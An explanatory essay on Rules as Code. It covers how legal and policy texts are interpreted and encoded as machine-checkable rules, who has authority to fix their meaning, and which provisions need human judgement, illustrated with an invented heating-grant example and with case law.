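# Turning law and policy into approved rules that machines can check

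## What it means to turn a legal text into a machine check

Statutes, regulations, contracts and company policies set conditions, such as who may draw a benefit, who needs a licence and which payments two managers must sign. These texts were written for human readers, but software now applies many of them. First, someone has to restate each condition in a form that a computer can test against the facts of a case. When governments do this for their own rules, ideally while still drafting them, the practice is called Rules as Code. Restating a rule involves deciding what it means, and even a one-sentence rule can require several such decisions.

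### One rule, from text to payment

In this invented example, a council pays a heating grant to residents aged 66 or over whose weekly income is below 300, unless they live in residential care. This rule is the source text, meaning the constitution, statute, regulation, contract or policy that a requirement comes from.

An applicant aged 70 lives in her own flat in the council's area. Her income over the last four weeks was 280, 280, 280 and 340. She qualifies on the four-week average of 295, but not on the latest week's 340, and the wording doesn't specify which figure counts. An officer working from a paper file could ask a colleague, or give her the benefit of the doubt and deal with the next case when it came. With a program, someone has to choose the figure before the first application arrives. If nobody at the council has chosen, the programmer does, possibly without noticing. For example,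 if the income database holds only the most recent figure, the program will use the latest week's income.

The text therefore has to be interpreted before anyone writes code. An authorised interpreter is the person or body entitled to settle what the source text means for a given purpose. Here, the interpreter decides that weekly income is the average over the four complete weeks before the application. The interpreter must also settle whether income is measured before or after tax, whether a partner's income counts, and whether the applicant must be 66 when she applies or when the council pays. Someone recovering from a hip operation may spend six weeks in a care home, and no database field can show whether she "lives" there. Suppose the interpreter chooses the applicant's own income before tax and the date of application, and leaves the care-home question to a caseworker, who records a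 yes or a no for each applicant. A human finding is a judgement that a person enters into the program in this way.

The council can now write down a requirement, one precise statement of what the source text demands, permits or forbids, as the interpreter has settled it. The council must pay the grant to any resident who is at least 66 on the date of application, whose own income before tax averaged less than 300 a week over the four complete weeks before that date, and who does not then live in residential care. From this a programmer writes an encoding, a version of the rule in a formal language that a computer can execute:

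```
eligible = is_resident
           and age_on_application_date >= 66
           and average(last_four_weekly_incomes) < 300
           and not lives_in_residential_care
```

Even here a small choice can change the outcome. If a programmer rounds the average to a whole number before comparing it with 300, an applicant whose average was 299.60 will be refused. To catch such mistakes, someone works out the right answers to a set of test cases by hand, and the programmer compares them with the encoding's output.

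| Applicant (all council residents) | Last four weekly incomes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 70, at home | 280, 280, 280, 340 | Pay |
| Aged 70, at home | 300, 300, 300, 300 | Refuse |
| Turns 66 on the day she applies, at home | 250, 250, 250, 250 | Pay |
| Aged 70, lives in a care home | 250, 250, 250, 250 | Refuse |
| Aged 70, at home | 280, 280, no record, 280 | Unknown |

For the last row, a program that stores the missing week as zero would compute an average of 210 and pay. The four lines above contain no instruction for missing records, so the programmer has to add one and may have to ask the interpreter what it should be.

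The four lines are only a programmer's interpretation of the rule until someone with the authority to accept the encoding does so. The council keeps an approval record of who accepted which encoding of which source text, when, on what evidence and under what authority.

An approved encoding doesn't affect payments until the council builds it into a control, a measure that enforces or checks the requirement in a working system. Here the payment software runs the encoding before it releases any money. It pays if the result is "true", stops the payment if it is "false" and passes the case to a caseworker if it is "unknown". The Service Innovation Lab's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report*, which records a 2018 New Zealand government trial, describes a similar arrangement. If five things must happen before an agency may authorise a payment, the agency can build that list into its systems,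 so that it knows what it must do and collects evidence that it has done it.

### The same gap in real rules

Public servants in New South Wales had to encode a grant for parents of children "aged four and a half to eighteen". *Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), an OECD working paper, takes the example from Matthew Waddington, who drafts legislation for the government of Jersey. Any parent knows roughly what "four and a half" means, but half of a 365-day year is 182.5 days. If a program measures age from the minute of birth, a child born at 7 a.m. reaches four and a half at 7 p.m., and a parent who applies at lunchtime that day is rejected. Counting six calendar months can give a different day again. Waddington argues that drafters leave such gaps everywhere because human readers fill them without effort.

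New Zealand's Holidays Act gives employees four weeks of paid leave a year. The New Zealand team found that "week" in the Act is based on a forty-hour week from Monday to Friday. If someone works irregular shifts, neither the employer nor the payroll software can easily calculate how much leave is left or how much of it an absence uses.

In a more telling case, the team's own sample code differs from the legislative text written alongside it. The team wrote a simplified formula for a subsidy on local property taxes as legislative text, structured English and software. The formula divides by the number of dependants, so a household with none would make the program divide by zero. To avoid this, the code replaces zero with one, and a comment gives only the arithmetical reason. This treats a household with no dependants as if it had one, which nothing in the legislative text calls for. The code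 also groups the terms differently from the text. For an income of 20,000 dollars, two dependants and a property tax bill of 2,000, the code returns 12.50, while the formula as written, under the usual order of operations, gives minus 1.48 million. The Service Innovation Lab presented the work as a very simplistic proof of concept, and neither number affects what real ratepayers receive. Still, the same report credits writing text and code side by side with "eliminating translation errors", although drafters and a developer produced these few lines together and the two versions differ in two places.

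### Readable, executable, evaluable

Writers on the subject use overlapping terms for different things. A text is machine-readable when a computer can process its structure. Britain and New Zealand, for example, publish their statutes in XML, a format that labels the parts of a document so that a program can find a given section. The labels don't let the program work out whether the 70-year-old gets her grant. That requires a machine-executable version, which is code that runs. Mohun and Roberts and the Service Innovation Lab call this "machine-consumable". But *Introducing Rules as Code*, a page from GovCMS, the Australian government's shared website platform, uses "machine readable" for code that calculates entitlements and checks compliance, so readers who meet the phrase have to look at what the code does to know which kind it is.

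A condition is machine-evaluable if a computer can test it against supplied facts and return either a definite result or an explicit "unknown". Code can run without evaluating much. In the heating grant, the income condition is machine-evaluable. The care-home condition, as the interpreter has left it, is not, because the caseworker evaluates it and the program only uses the resulting yes or no.

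The terms rule, requirement and control also need to be kept distinct, mainly because the distinction helps locate faults. The rule is what the source text says, including the vague term "weekly income". The requirement adds the four weeks, the tax basis and the date. The control adds what happens to the money. If the woman with an average of 295 isn't paid, the interpreter may have chosen the latest week, in which case her dispute is about the requirement. If the interpreter chose the average and she still isn't paid, she should look for a mistake in the code, the data or the payment system, and a technician can probably fix it.

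Encoding a rule is different from automating a decision. In France, a tool called LexImpact runs an encoded version of income tax law so that members of parliament can see how a proposed reform would affect taxpayers, but it does not determine anyone's tax bill. The council could likewise put its encoding on a website for residents to try their own figures, and leave every decision to officers. Advocates of Rules as Code rely on this distinction. Mohun and Roberts deny that the practice is about replacing judges or human discretion, and the OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) states that the legal text remains binding and that encoded law "does not decide individual cases". Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, quotes Waddington's suggestion that Rules as Code is not really about automating legal decisions.

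Diver is more cautious, arguing that legal rules have value only when someone interprets them in light of the circumstances in which they are applied, and that their open wording is part of how they work. Diver also notes that people may treat a benefits calculator's output as legally accurate when it is not. Mohun and Roberts concede a similar point: many people file their tax returns through software and accept that they have probably complied because the software indicates it. The distinction between encoding a rule and deciding a case is sound, but it protects people only when someone checks the output. A resident who reads "not eligible" on the council's website may never apply, in which case the calculator's result is in effect the final decision.

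### One text, many private translations

According to the OECD, public authorities, service providers and technology vendors each translate the same legal texts into code separately for each system. The results duplicate one another and do not always agree, and outsiders can rarely see the reasoning behind them. A new practice would not be needed if each rule were coded once, in the open.

The Service Innovation Lab traced how this happens even along a single chain from legislation to code. Policy analysts and drafters write the legislation. Rules analysts and lawyers restate it as business rules, guided by their own organisation's priorities. Developers then turn those rules into code. Each group works from output it did not help produce, so when the policy changes, "Change A" becomes A1, then A2, then A3 by the time it reaches the software. Other organisations run their own chains from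 the same text. If the council's payment system averages four weeks of income while a local charity's calculator uses only the latest week, the two will give the same woman opposite answers, and she has no way to find out why.

The problem is worse in older systems. Mohun and Roberts point out that many governments still run benefit payments on software that is decades old. The people who knew why a calculation works as it does may have left, and programmers must update the software by hand whenever the law changes.

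The cost of the repetition is harder to establish. Mohun and Roberts cite an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that administering and complying with government rules costs Australia 94 billion dollars, but this figure covers every kind of compliance work and does not isolate the cost of translating rules into code. They also cite reports that New Zealand's benefits office appears to have spent decades wrongly telling some applicants that they could get no support until their redundancy money ran out. An official encoding would have helped there only if it had been right and staff had consulted it.

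The Rules as Code remedy is for government to write and publish one official encoding that agencies, firms and charities can all use. A mistake in that encoding would then affect everyone who relied on it. Mohun and Roberts also raise the concern that official code could lock in one interpretation of a law whose meaning should be able to change over time. They answer that software already applies privately coded rules that the public cannot inspect, and that published code at least gives auditors and critics something to examine. This is a good argument for publishing the code, but it gives less reason to think that the official reading will be right or that someone will promptly correct it if it is wrong.

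### How the practice began

People have tried to make law computable for more than sixty years. Mohun and Roberts trace the idea from a 1960 conference on law and electronics through later work on drafting statutes in a standardised logical syntax. In the 1980s researchers began to write statutes as logic programs, which derive conclusions from stated rules and facts; a 1986 paper did this for the British Nationality Act. Meanwhile, tax offices, benefit agencies and software firms coded rules for their own use. In 2018 New Zealand's Better Rules trial brought together people who draft legislation and people who code it. Over three weeks, a core team of nine from the tax department, the business ministry, the office that drafts bills and a private software company worked on two existing Acts. They first drew diagrams of the concepts and decisions in each Act, then wrote legal text and code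 from the same diagrams. They concluded that machine-consumable rules are difficult to produce when the policy and legislation were made without that use in mind, and that some legislation is not worth encoding at all, such as a one-off provision that sets up a public body. They ran out of time to test whether draft code would let people try out a rule before it was enacted. At a summit of digitally advanced governments in February 2018, Estonia's chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, called legislation as code the most transformative idea of the event.

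Mohun and Roberts credit the New Zealand team with coining the term Rules as Code, and *Cracking the Code* explained the idea to other governments in 2020. The paper distinguishes two senses of the term. The first is the coded rules themselves, which businesses had been producing for years. The second is a way of making rules in which government drafts the official code along with the text. Mohun and Roberts knew of no government that had adopted the second on a large scale. Progress since then has been modest. GovCMS reported in June 2025 that a twelve-month pilot had delivered 14 experimental projects with 12 Australian agencies, and that it was in the early stages of moving to production. The OECD counts initiatives in seven countries, and in 2026 it proposed a narrower term, Law as Code, for encodings of law in force that the state itself authorises and shares. Diver finds no settled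 consensus on what Rules as Code covers or what it should try to achieve.

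## Who has the authority to fix what a rule means

Interpretive authority is the power to settle what a text means so that other people have to act on the answer. It comes from an office, a statute or an agreement. Legal expertise makes a reading more likely to be right, but even a correct reading binds nobody without that authority. For example, the council's interpreter decided that "weekly income" in the heating grant meant a four-week average. A professor of welfare law might prefer the latest week's figure and have better reasons for it, but the payment software would still use the average because the council gave the interpreter the job of deciding.

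A doubtful reading can also be binding. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), a doctor and a health insurer had a contract that sent disputes to an arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties choose. The arbitrator decided that the contract let the doctor bring claims on behalf of other doctors too. The insurer argued at the US Supreme Court that this was a mistake. The Court let the ruling stand without deciding whether the insurer was right, because both sides had agreed to accept the arbitrator's reading.

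Most encodings draw on expertise but have no authority. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to DAPRECO, a research library that encodes the EU's data protection regulation. The library contains 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive rules (which define what counts as what), but no court or regulator has to follow any of them.

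An organisation also can't avoid the question of authority by hiring skilled people, because they disagree too. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. None of their rules matched exactly. When the researchers also counted rules that differed in form but corresponded in meaning, agreement rose to about 3 per cent. Some of the mismatches are differences of style, because two coders can divide a sentence differently and still reach the same result in every case. The figures therefore don't prove that the three held different views of copyright law. But someone still has to work out which mismatches are about law, and have the authority to choose between the versions.

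### Who settles each kind of text

| Source text | Who settles the meaning first | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The legislature and government, when they act under it | Usually a supreme or constitutional court |
| Statute | The department or agency that administers it | The courts |
| Regulation | The agency that made it | The courts |
| Contract | The parties, if they agree | A court, or an arbitrator if the contract provides for one |
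| Organisational policy | The body that owns it | A court, if the policy affects someone's legal rights |

Nearly every encoding rests on a reading from the middle column. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization* explains why. In some legal systems only judges can give an authentic interpretation, and they do so only when a dispute reaches them and only for the provisions that decided the case. The council's four-week average could be in use for twenty years without a judge reviewing it, and during that time it would be a provisional reading that everyone treats as final.

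Not every constitution gives courts the final authority to interpret it. The Dutch constitution forbids judges to review whether an act of parliament complies with it, so parliament's view prevails. In Germany, an ordinary judge who thinks a modern federal statute is unconstitutional can't set it aside and must refer the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. An encoder who hears that a court doubts whether a German statute is constitutional should therefore continue encoding it.

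In Commonwealth countries, the courts interpret legislation, including legislation that ministers make themselves. A minister who dislikes a court's reading can ask parliament to change the words, but can't declare that the old words meant something else. People outside the law often assume that the government decides what its own rules mean. The Computer-Readable Legislation Project (CRLP), run by Jersey's drafting office, complains that technologists make this mistake when they talk of "government regulations".

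Neither party to a contract can settle its meaning alone. When a supplier encodes a discount clause and starts sending invoices, the code records the supplier's reading, which the customer may dispute. If the customer accepts that reading, the two have settled the meaning between themselves. Some contracts go further and make the code itself binding.

The owner of an organisational policy has the most freedom to decide what it means. A company's board can decide what "reasonable travel expenses" means and change that meaning later, unless the policy forms part of its employees' contracts. Public bodies have less freedom. In *Tesco Stores v Dundee City Council* (2012), the UK Supreme Court held that judges, not the planning authority, decide what a published planning policy means. A court might well take the same approach to "weekly income" in a British council's published heating grant policy.

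### When authority moves: *Loper Bright*

The answers in the table can change while the source text stays the same. From 1984, US courts followed a rule named after the case *Chevron*. If a federal statute was silent or ambiguous on a point, judges accepted a reasonable reading adopted by the agency in charge of the statute, even if they would have chosen another. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on 28 June 2024.

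The case concerned a federal fisheries agency's regulation that required some herring boats to carry observers and pay for them, which the agency estimated would cost up to 710 dollars a day. The fisheries statute lets the agency require observers on boats but does not expressly make the owners in that fishery pay for them. Two appeals courts upheld the regulation under *Chevron*. The Supreme Court held that judges must use independent judgment to find the best reading of a statute. They may treat the agency's view as informative but may not defer to it just because the text is ambiguous. The Court sent the cases back without deciding who pays.

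Suppose a software firm had built a cost calculator for herring boats that treated the owner as the payer because the agency read the statute that way. The firm could expect a court to uphold any reasonable reading by the agency on 27 June but not on 28 June, even though the statute, the regulation and the code had not changed. The calculator still matched the regulation, but the firm now had much weaker grounds for claiming that it matched the statute, and no test of the software would have detected this.

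*Loper Bright* weakened some such encodings more than others, which is a reason to record what each reading rests on. The Court said that overruling *Chevron* did not in itself call into question earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions, so an encoding backed by one of those decisions is fairly safe. Where Congress has expressly given an agency power to define a term, the agency's definition still counts if it stays within that power. Encodings that rest only on an agency's view of an ambiguous statute are at risk. Encoders do gain some stability, because a court's reading of a statute normally lasts until Congress amends the text or a higher court disagrees. Under *Chevron*, an agency could replace one reasonable reading with another after an election, and every encoding built on the old reading had to change.

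### When a higher rule defeats a lower one

An encoder may read a rule correctly and still produce the wrong answer because another rule outranks it. In most countries a statute must comply with the constitution, and a regulation is valid only within the power that a statute gives its maker. Contracts and policies rank lower still. For example, an employer can't contract out of the minimum wage, and an internal policy can't take away what a contract grants.

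When two rules conflict, the effect on the losing rule varies. A national court in the EU must immediately disregard a domestic statute that conflicts with directly applicable EU law, without waiting for parliament to repeal it. The encoder then has to change the code, even though the statute still looks valid in the official text. British courts can declare an act of parliament incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but the act stays in force and officials go on applying it, so the code should stay as it is until parliament acts.

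The heating grant could have the same problem. The council's interpreter chose income before tax, but suppose the national act that lets councils pay such grants defines income as income after tax. An applicant with 310 before tax and 280 after tax would fail the council's test but pass the act's. An encoder who notices this should report it to the interpreter and leave the code unchanged in the meantime, because deciding which rule prevails is a matter of interpretation. If the act clearly governs, the interpreter revises the requirement, and the encoder changes the definition and records the old one.

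Sometimes lawyers can disagree about whether the higher rule applies at all, for example because the act's definition might cover only one kind of grant. The council can then run both versions, pay or refuse automatically where they agree, and send the other applicants to a caseworker until the lawyers settle the question. Two rules of equal rank can also conflict. Courts tend to prefer the later rule to the earlier and the specific to the general, but an older specific rule may conflict with a newer general one, and a program can't be left to pick between them by default.

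CRLP describes how these layers build on one another when banks vet new customers. The drafting office would publish the bare if-then structure of the legislation. The government department would add its interpretation of the legislation, the regulator would add its guidance, and each bank would add its own business rules. CRLP warns that each layer depends on further assumptions that are more open to challenge in court than those in the layers below. If a judge rejects the department's interpretation, whatever the regulator and the banks built on it fails too. A bank can find the affected parts quickly only if its software keeps the layers separate.

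### What legal status the encoding should have

Mohun and Roberts proposed that governments create an official version of their rules for machines, but an "official" version can have very different legal weight. This matters when the encoding contains a mistake. Suppose parliament had enacted the heating grant as a statute for people with income "below 300", but the published encoding accepts 300 or less. A resident whose average income is exactly 300 runs the encoding, gets "eligible" and fills her oil tank, relying on that result. The council then refuses the grant.

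The most ambitious proposal would give the code the same standing as the prose. An undated version of *Law as Code*, from Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (SPRIND), comes close. It proposes publishing each legal norm both as text and as "official legal code", kept in a central repository as the "single source of truth" for law in action. The best argument for equal status is democratic. Software already works out people's taxes and benefits, and no parliament votes on it. If legislators enacted the code, the code that runs would go through the same process as the prose. An entry on an Austrian pilot in the OECD's *Global AI Initiative Database* adds that encoding a law while it is being made would capture the intent exactly, though the New Zealand team's mismatched subsidy formula is a reason to doubt that the code would match the intent exactly.

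CRLP reports that a minority in the field would go further and make the code the official source, then generate the English from it. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language* acknowledges that law written first as code is rigorous and verifiable, but says the approach is limited by how few people are fluent in both law and logic. Few legislators are likely to be among them, and the democratic argument is much weaker if legislators can't read what they enact.

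If the prose and the code have equal status, both the resident with an income of 300 and the council that refused her relied on the law. Canada has long experience of this problem, because its federal statutes have equally authoritative English and French versions. When the two differ, courts look for a meaning they share and then check it against what parliament intended. "Below 300" and "300 or less" give different answers for an income of exactly 300, so a judge would have to decide from the purpose of the grant. If one version is ambiguous and the other is plain, Canadian courts start from the plain one. Between prose and code, that would nearly always be the code. "Weekly income" in the prose would therefore tend to mean whatever the programmer had typed, and the code would gradually settle every question the drafters had left open.

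Under the OECD consultation's more cautious position, the state authorises an encoding, but the prose outranks it. SPRIND's current description of its initiative also calls for a state-authorised version, but doesn't specify whether code or prose prevails if they conflict. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) provides the best argument for having such an encoding. It applies Italy's electoral law to the votes cast in the 2022 general election and finds that ambiguities in the text lead to different outcomes, so they can affect who sits in parliament. One authorised version would at least give everybody the same provisional answer, which the courts could still correct.

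The OECD also maintains that such an encoding does not affect the interpretation of the law, and that interpretive and discretionary elements will stay visible as such. Those elements can stay visible, but it is hard to believe that interpretation is unaffected. Nobody can encode "weekly income" as a number without choosing a period, and once every agency and payroll firm uses the state's choice, a citizen who reads the statute differently has to argue against all of them. SPRIND is more candid about this. On its page, it asks whether the state should determine "with binding effect" how software understands and applies the law, and presents Law as Code as the way to do so. It also insists there that the infrastructure neither changes the law nor decides individual cases.

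If the prose takes precedence over the code, the resident with 300 has no right to the grant, and she may have no remedy. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired US Navy welder asked a Navy office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The office gave him an out-of-date answer, and he followed it and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court ruled against him because only a statute can authorise payments from the Treasury, whatever an official may have told him. Courts are more willing to protect people who relied on official advice if they face punishment. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the Court overturned a man's conviction for demonstrating "near" a courthouse because the police had told him he could protest across the street. German law often lets people keep a benefit that an authority granted by mistake if they have already spent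 it in good faith. That wouldn't help the resident, because she had only the encoding's output and never received a decision.

CRLP proposes that the encoding be explanatory material, with no more legal force than an official leaflet, and reports that most people working on Rules as Code agree. It argues that a drafting office should add as little as possible to the words of the legislation. An encoding that sets out only the "if", "and", "or" and "not" of the text gives a court little to disagree with, and others can build on it at their own risk. CRLP acknowledges that such an encoding leaves out case law and general principles, so it might show that a child has committed an offence even though the child is too young to be criminally liable. The approach is easy to defend on constitutional grounds, but the resident with 300 would have a weaker complaint than under the OECD's approach, because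 the state offered the code only as an explanation of the statute.

The subordinate version seems the best of these, provided that the state accepts responsibility for its own mistakes. In Australia, the tax commissioner issues public rulings on what tax law means, and a taxpayer who relies on one is protected if it turns out to be wrong. The courts still have final authority to interpret the statute. A legislature could make the same promise for an authorised encoding. Errors would then cost the government money, which would give it a reason to test the code properly. The promise wouldn't solve disputes between private parties, though. If a tenant relies on an encoding that misstates a rent rule, protecting the tenant means that the landlord pays for the state's mistake.

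### How far the German and OECD work has got

The official documents describe preparatory work. SPRIND initiated the OECD consultation, which dates from July 2026 and has three phases: mapping existing initiatives, developing common principles and requirements, and creating a shared reference framework. SPRIND is still defining the concept and hopes to start reference implementations. Its requirements for Law as Code include binding procedures for review and authorisation and a constitutionally sound allocation of responsibility, which are the hardest parts of the problem.

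The German government has made a modest start on encoding law. Its modernisation agenda aims to make automation possible, for example through Law as Code, according to Behörden Spiegel (2026), a newspaper for public officials. In *Law as Code*, a set of slides from the federal digital ministry, Matthias Schmid describes the encoded version as existing in parallel with the prose but doesn't say which takes precedence. The next steps he lists are pilot projects, a drafting tool for federal ministries, training and written guidance. The pilots will test Rulemapping, a method that turns legal provisions into visual decision trees.

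The ministry, BMDS, is also seeking up to three suppliers of Law as Code software for law-making. Under its tender notice of 22 June, *Rahmenvereinbarung über die Bereitstellung einer Software sowie begleitender Unterstützungsleistungen* (2026), the agreement would run for 48 months and cost at most 4 million euros.

A larger trial may follow. The technology blog mobiFlip reported in *Gesetze als Programmcode* in November 2026 that Germany's digital ministers had approved a three-year test by federal, state and local government, starting in early 2027. People would still decide cases that involve discretion. The test would draw on a project in Thuringia that, according to the state ministry, has successfully checked several dozen building applications.

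Austria is at an earlier stage. According to news.at's *Law as Code*, a parliamentary committee voted on 30 September 2026 to ask the government for a report on law as code, with the condition that the statutory text remain binding. The committee rejected a Green motion for a full strategy that included statutory protection against automated decisions. The sponsors of both proposals agreed that people need an effective way to challenge such decisions.

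## Which rules a machine can test and which need human judgement

For the heating grant, the council's interpreter defined "weekly income" by choosing a period and a tax basis, so that a computer could calculate it. The interpreter left a caseworker to decide whether someone "lives in residential care". Lawyers call this the difference between rules and standards. A rule, in this narrower sense, makes the outcome depend on facts that anyone can check. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is an example. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, names the quality that matters and leaves someone to judge whether it is present.

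Some rules are hard to encode, and an interpreter can sometimes replace a standard with a number. The remedy depends on what is causing the doubt.

### What makes a provision doubtful

A provision is ambiguous when its wording has two or more meanings. Ma and Wilson (2021), in *The Legislative Recipe*, take an example from Layman Allen, who spent decades applying logic to legal drafting. Suppose a statute gives people a grant "unless" they have savings above 10,000. This may mean only that people with savings up to that limit get the grant, which leaves open whether people with more can get it under another provision. It may also mean that people with more can never get it. Each such connection doubles the number of possible readings, so a sentence with three of them has eight. Allen found eight readings of one section of an American sales statute, although courts tended to adopt only one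 because other sections supported it.

A term is vague when it lacks a clear boundary. In *Cox v. Louisiana*, the demonstrators had to stay away from anywhere "near" a courthouse. The courthouse steps are near it and a field ten miles away isn't, but people can reasonably disagree about the far side of the street.

A general term has open texture when its wording does not settle whether it applies to some unforeseen cases. For example, a statute about "letters" may have caused no trouble for a century before people began sending email, which the word may or may not cover.

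Discretion is a power to choose between outcomes. If the council "may" waive the income limit in cases of hardship, an officer still has to decide whether to waive it, even when everyone agrees that the applicant faces hardship.

An interpreter can resolve an ambiguity permanently by choosing one reading. An interpreter can also set a precise cutoff for a vague term, but nearly identical cases will then be treated differently. Drafters often choose vague words on purpose, while Ma and Wilson note that uncertainty about sentence structure is more often accidental. No definition can eliminate open texture, because the definition will contain general terms of its own. Replacing a discretion with a fixed formula removes the discretion, which can be unlawful. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), Britain's highest court held that an official with a discretion may adopt a policy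 but must stay willing to listen to someone with something new to say. A program that automatically refuses every applicant above a fixed limit doesn't meet that requirement.

### Vehicles in the park

In the best-known example, published in 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but Hart asked whether it also covered bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that a general word has a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of debatable ones, which people can't settle by logic alone and somebody has to decide.

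Suppose the park installs a gate with a camera and a program that opens it or keeps it shut. The encoder has little to decide about the car except where the park begins. The encoder needs a test for the bicycle and the roller skates, but every simple test misclassifies something. Banning anything with a motor keeps out electric wheelchairs and lets in a horse-drawn cart, while banning anything with wheels keeps out prams. A list of named objects avoids these errors, but the encoder must then choose what happens to an object that isn't on it. When electric scooters appear, the gate's default setting determines whether they get in, even though the park authority has made no decision about them. A careful encoder would have the program return "unknown" and call a warden, who must then make the choice that Hart described.

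Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied in the same year with an example. Some residents want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Others think it an eyesore and cite the ban on vehicles. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the ban should apply. Fuller concluded that people can't identify even the easy cases from the word alone. The car seems easy because almost any purpose the ban might have, such as safety or quiet, would exclude it.

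The truck is a worse problem for an encoder than the bicycle. The program recognises a truck, finds it on the list and keeps the gate shut. It never returns "unknown", so no warden hears about the case. The encoder could try to write the purpose into the test. A ban on vehicles "able to move under their own power" would still exclude the memorial, because the truck works. A ban on vehicles "being driven" would allow the truck on its pedestal, but also every parked car. To find a better condition, the encoder would have to know whether the ban protects toddlers, lawns or quiet, and whether a monument conflicts with that purpose. The residents are arguing about more or less the same questions.

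Fuller made a similar point using a fact that a sensor could measure, whether someone is asleep. In his example, a rule forbids sleeping in a railway station. One man dozes upright at three in the morning while he waits for a delayed train. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. A perfect sleep detector would report the first man and miss the second.

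Frederick Schauer, another legal philosopher, disagreed with Fuller's conclusion in a 2008 article on the example. He argued that the truck shows only that a clear rule can produce a bad result. He also argued that a legal system may have good reasons to follow the words anyway, because the law becomes less predictable when officials consider the purpose of every rule before applying it. The park authority could adopt that view and tell the encoder to ban the truck. It should still let people apply for an exemption, because the program won't identify the cases that deserve one.

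### Three treatments of "lives in"

Someone interpreting a rule can settle a term that is hard to interpret with an authorised definition. For example, the council might decide that a person lives in residential care after 13 consecutive weeks in a care home. A program can test that against admission dates, and applicants can predict the result.

The interpreter can instead make the term a human finding, as the council did, and rely on a caseworker's yes or no.

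The remaining option is not to encode the care-home exclusion. The program then checks only age, residence in the council's area and income. If the applicant meets them, it reports that these three conditions are met and that an officer still has to consider the exclusion. It never returns "eligible", and the officer completes the case outside the program.

| Applicant who meets the other conditions | Defined as 13 weeks in a care home | Human finding | Left unencoded |
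|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks in a home after a hip operation, has kept her flat | Pay | Probably pay | Officer decides |
| Moved in for good two weeks ago, has sold his flat | Pay | Probably refuse | Officer decides |
| Fourteen weeks in a home after a stroke, returns to her flat on Friday | Refuse | Probably pay | Officer decides |

The definition gives the wrong answer for the last two applicants on any ordinary meaning of "lives in", but it may still be the right choice. Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer, argued in 1992 that rules cost more to make and standards cost more to apply, so a rule is worth making when the same situation comes up often. A council with thousands of care-home cases a year therefore has good reason to define the term, while a council with a dozen can ask a caseworker. The interpreter can also define only the clear cases and leave the rest to a caseworker. For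 example, anyone who has spent less than four weeks in a care home and still has a flat or house to return to doesn't live there, and anyone who has spent a year there and has no other home does.

Human findings can be inconsistent, since two caseworkers may answer differently on the same facts, and the wording on the screen can decide the answer without anyone noticing. If the screen shows "Is the applicant's current address a care home?", the caseworker will answer yes for the woman with the new hip. Leaving the provision out of the coded rules is safest for the law, but residents who read "meets three conditions" may think the money is coming. This option suits provisions that are almost entirely evaluative. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, encounters one in a German hospital rule that depends on "justified substantial doubts".

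### Age limits and proportionality in constitutions

Constitutions contain some rules that a machine can test and others that need human judgement. The US Constitution requires senators to be at least thirty and requires a majority of each chamber for it to do business. A machine can test both conditions once someone has settled when to measure age and which members to count. The Senate measures age when a member takes the oath, so Joe Biden qualified even though he was 29 when Delaware elected him in November 1972. He turned thirty later that month. A majority of 100 seats is 51, but the Senate counts only the members it has sworn in, so 50 are enough when two seats are vacant.

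Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries apply a proportionality test to laws that limit rights. Judges consider whether the law pursues a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm to the right. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy has expressed the last step as a formula. Its simplest version is

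W = I / J

where I is the seriousness of the interference with the right and J is the importance of the competing aim. Each is light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). If W is above 1 the right prevails, and if it is below 1 the law stands. At exactly 1 the legislature may decide.

Suppose a law bans demonstrations within 200 metres of a hospital. If the interference with protest is serious (4) and the patients' need for quiet is moderate (2), W is 2 and the ban fails. If the interference is only moderate, W is 1 and the ban can stay. A computer can do the division, but the parties disagree about whether the interference is serious, and whoever grades it decides the case. Alexy's full formula adds further factors, such as how reliable the evidence is, which need the same sort of grading. An encoder who fixed the grades in advance would be deciding future cases before anyone had heard the protesters.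 A machine can usefully test whether an official has recorded a finding on each of the four steps before a measure takes effect, but a badly reasoned finding would pass this procedural check.

Courts sometimes set a numerical limit for a constitutional standard. In the United States, a person arrested without a warrant is entitled to a prompt ruling by a judge on whether there were grounds for the arrest. In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a ruling within 48 hours is generally prompt enough, and that the government must justify a longer delay by showing an emergency or some other extraordinary circumstance. A jail's software can therefore flag anyone who has waited 48 hours without a ruling. But it can't certify that a ruling at hour 30 was lawful, because the Court added that even a shorter delay is unreasonable if, for example, the police used it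 to gather evidence to justify the arrest.

### Is encoding always interpretation?

Some writers hold that encoding is always an act of interpretation, even when the provision looks purely mechanical. The argument has four steps:

1. A program returns some result for every set of facts it accepts.
2. The source text leaves the result open for some of those sets of facts.
3. For those facts, somebody must therefore supply something that the text doesn't contain.
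4. To supply it as part of what the text requires is to interpret the text.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because even an encoder who has the program return "unknown" is deciding where the text stops giving an answer. The last premise matches ordinary usage, since lawyers call it interpretation when a judge does the same thing. The argument depends mainly on premise 2, and "always" holds only if every encoded text leaves something open. A defender could broaden "interpretation" to include understanding plain words, but the conclusion would then apply even to reading a bus timetable and would no longer help a council work out where it needs a lawyer.

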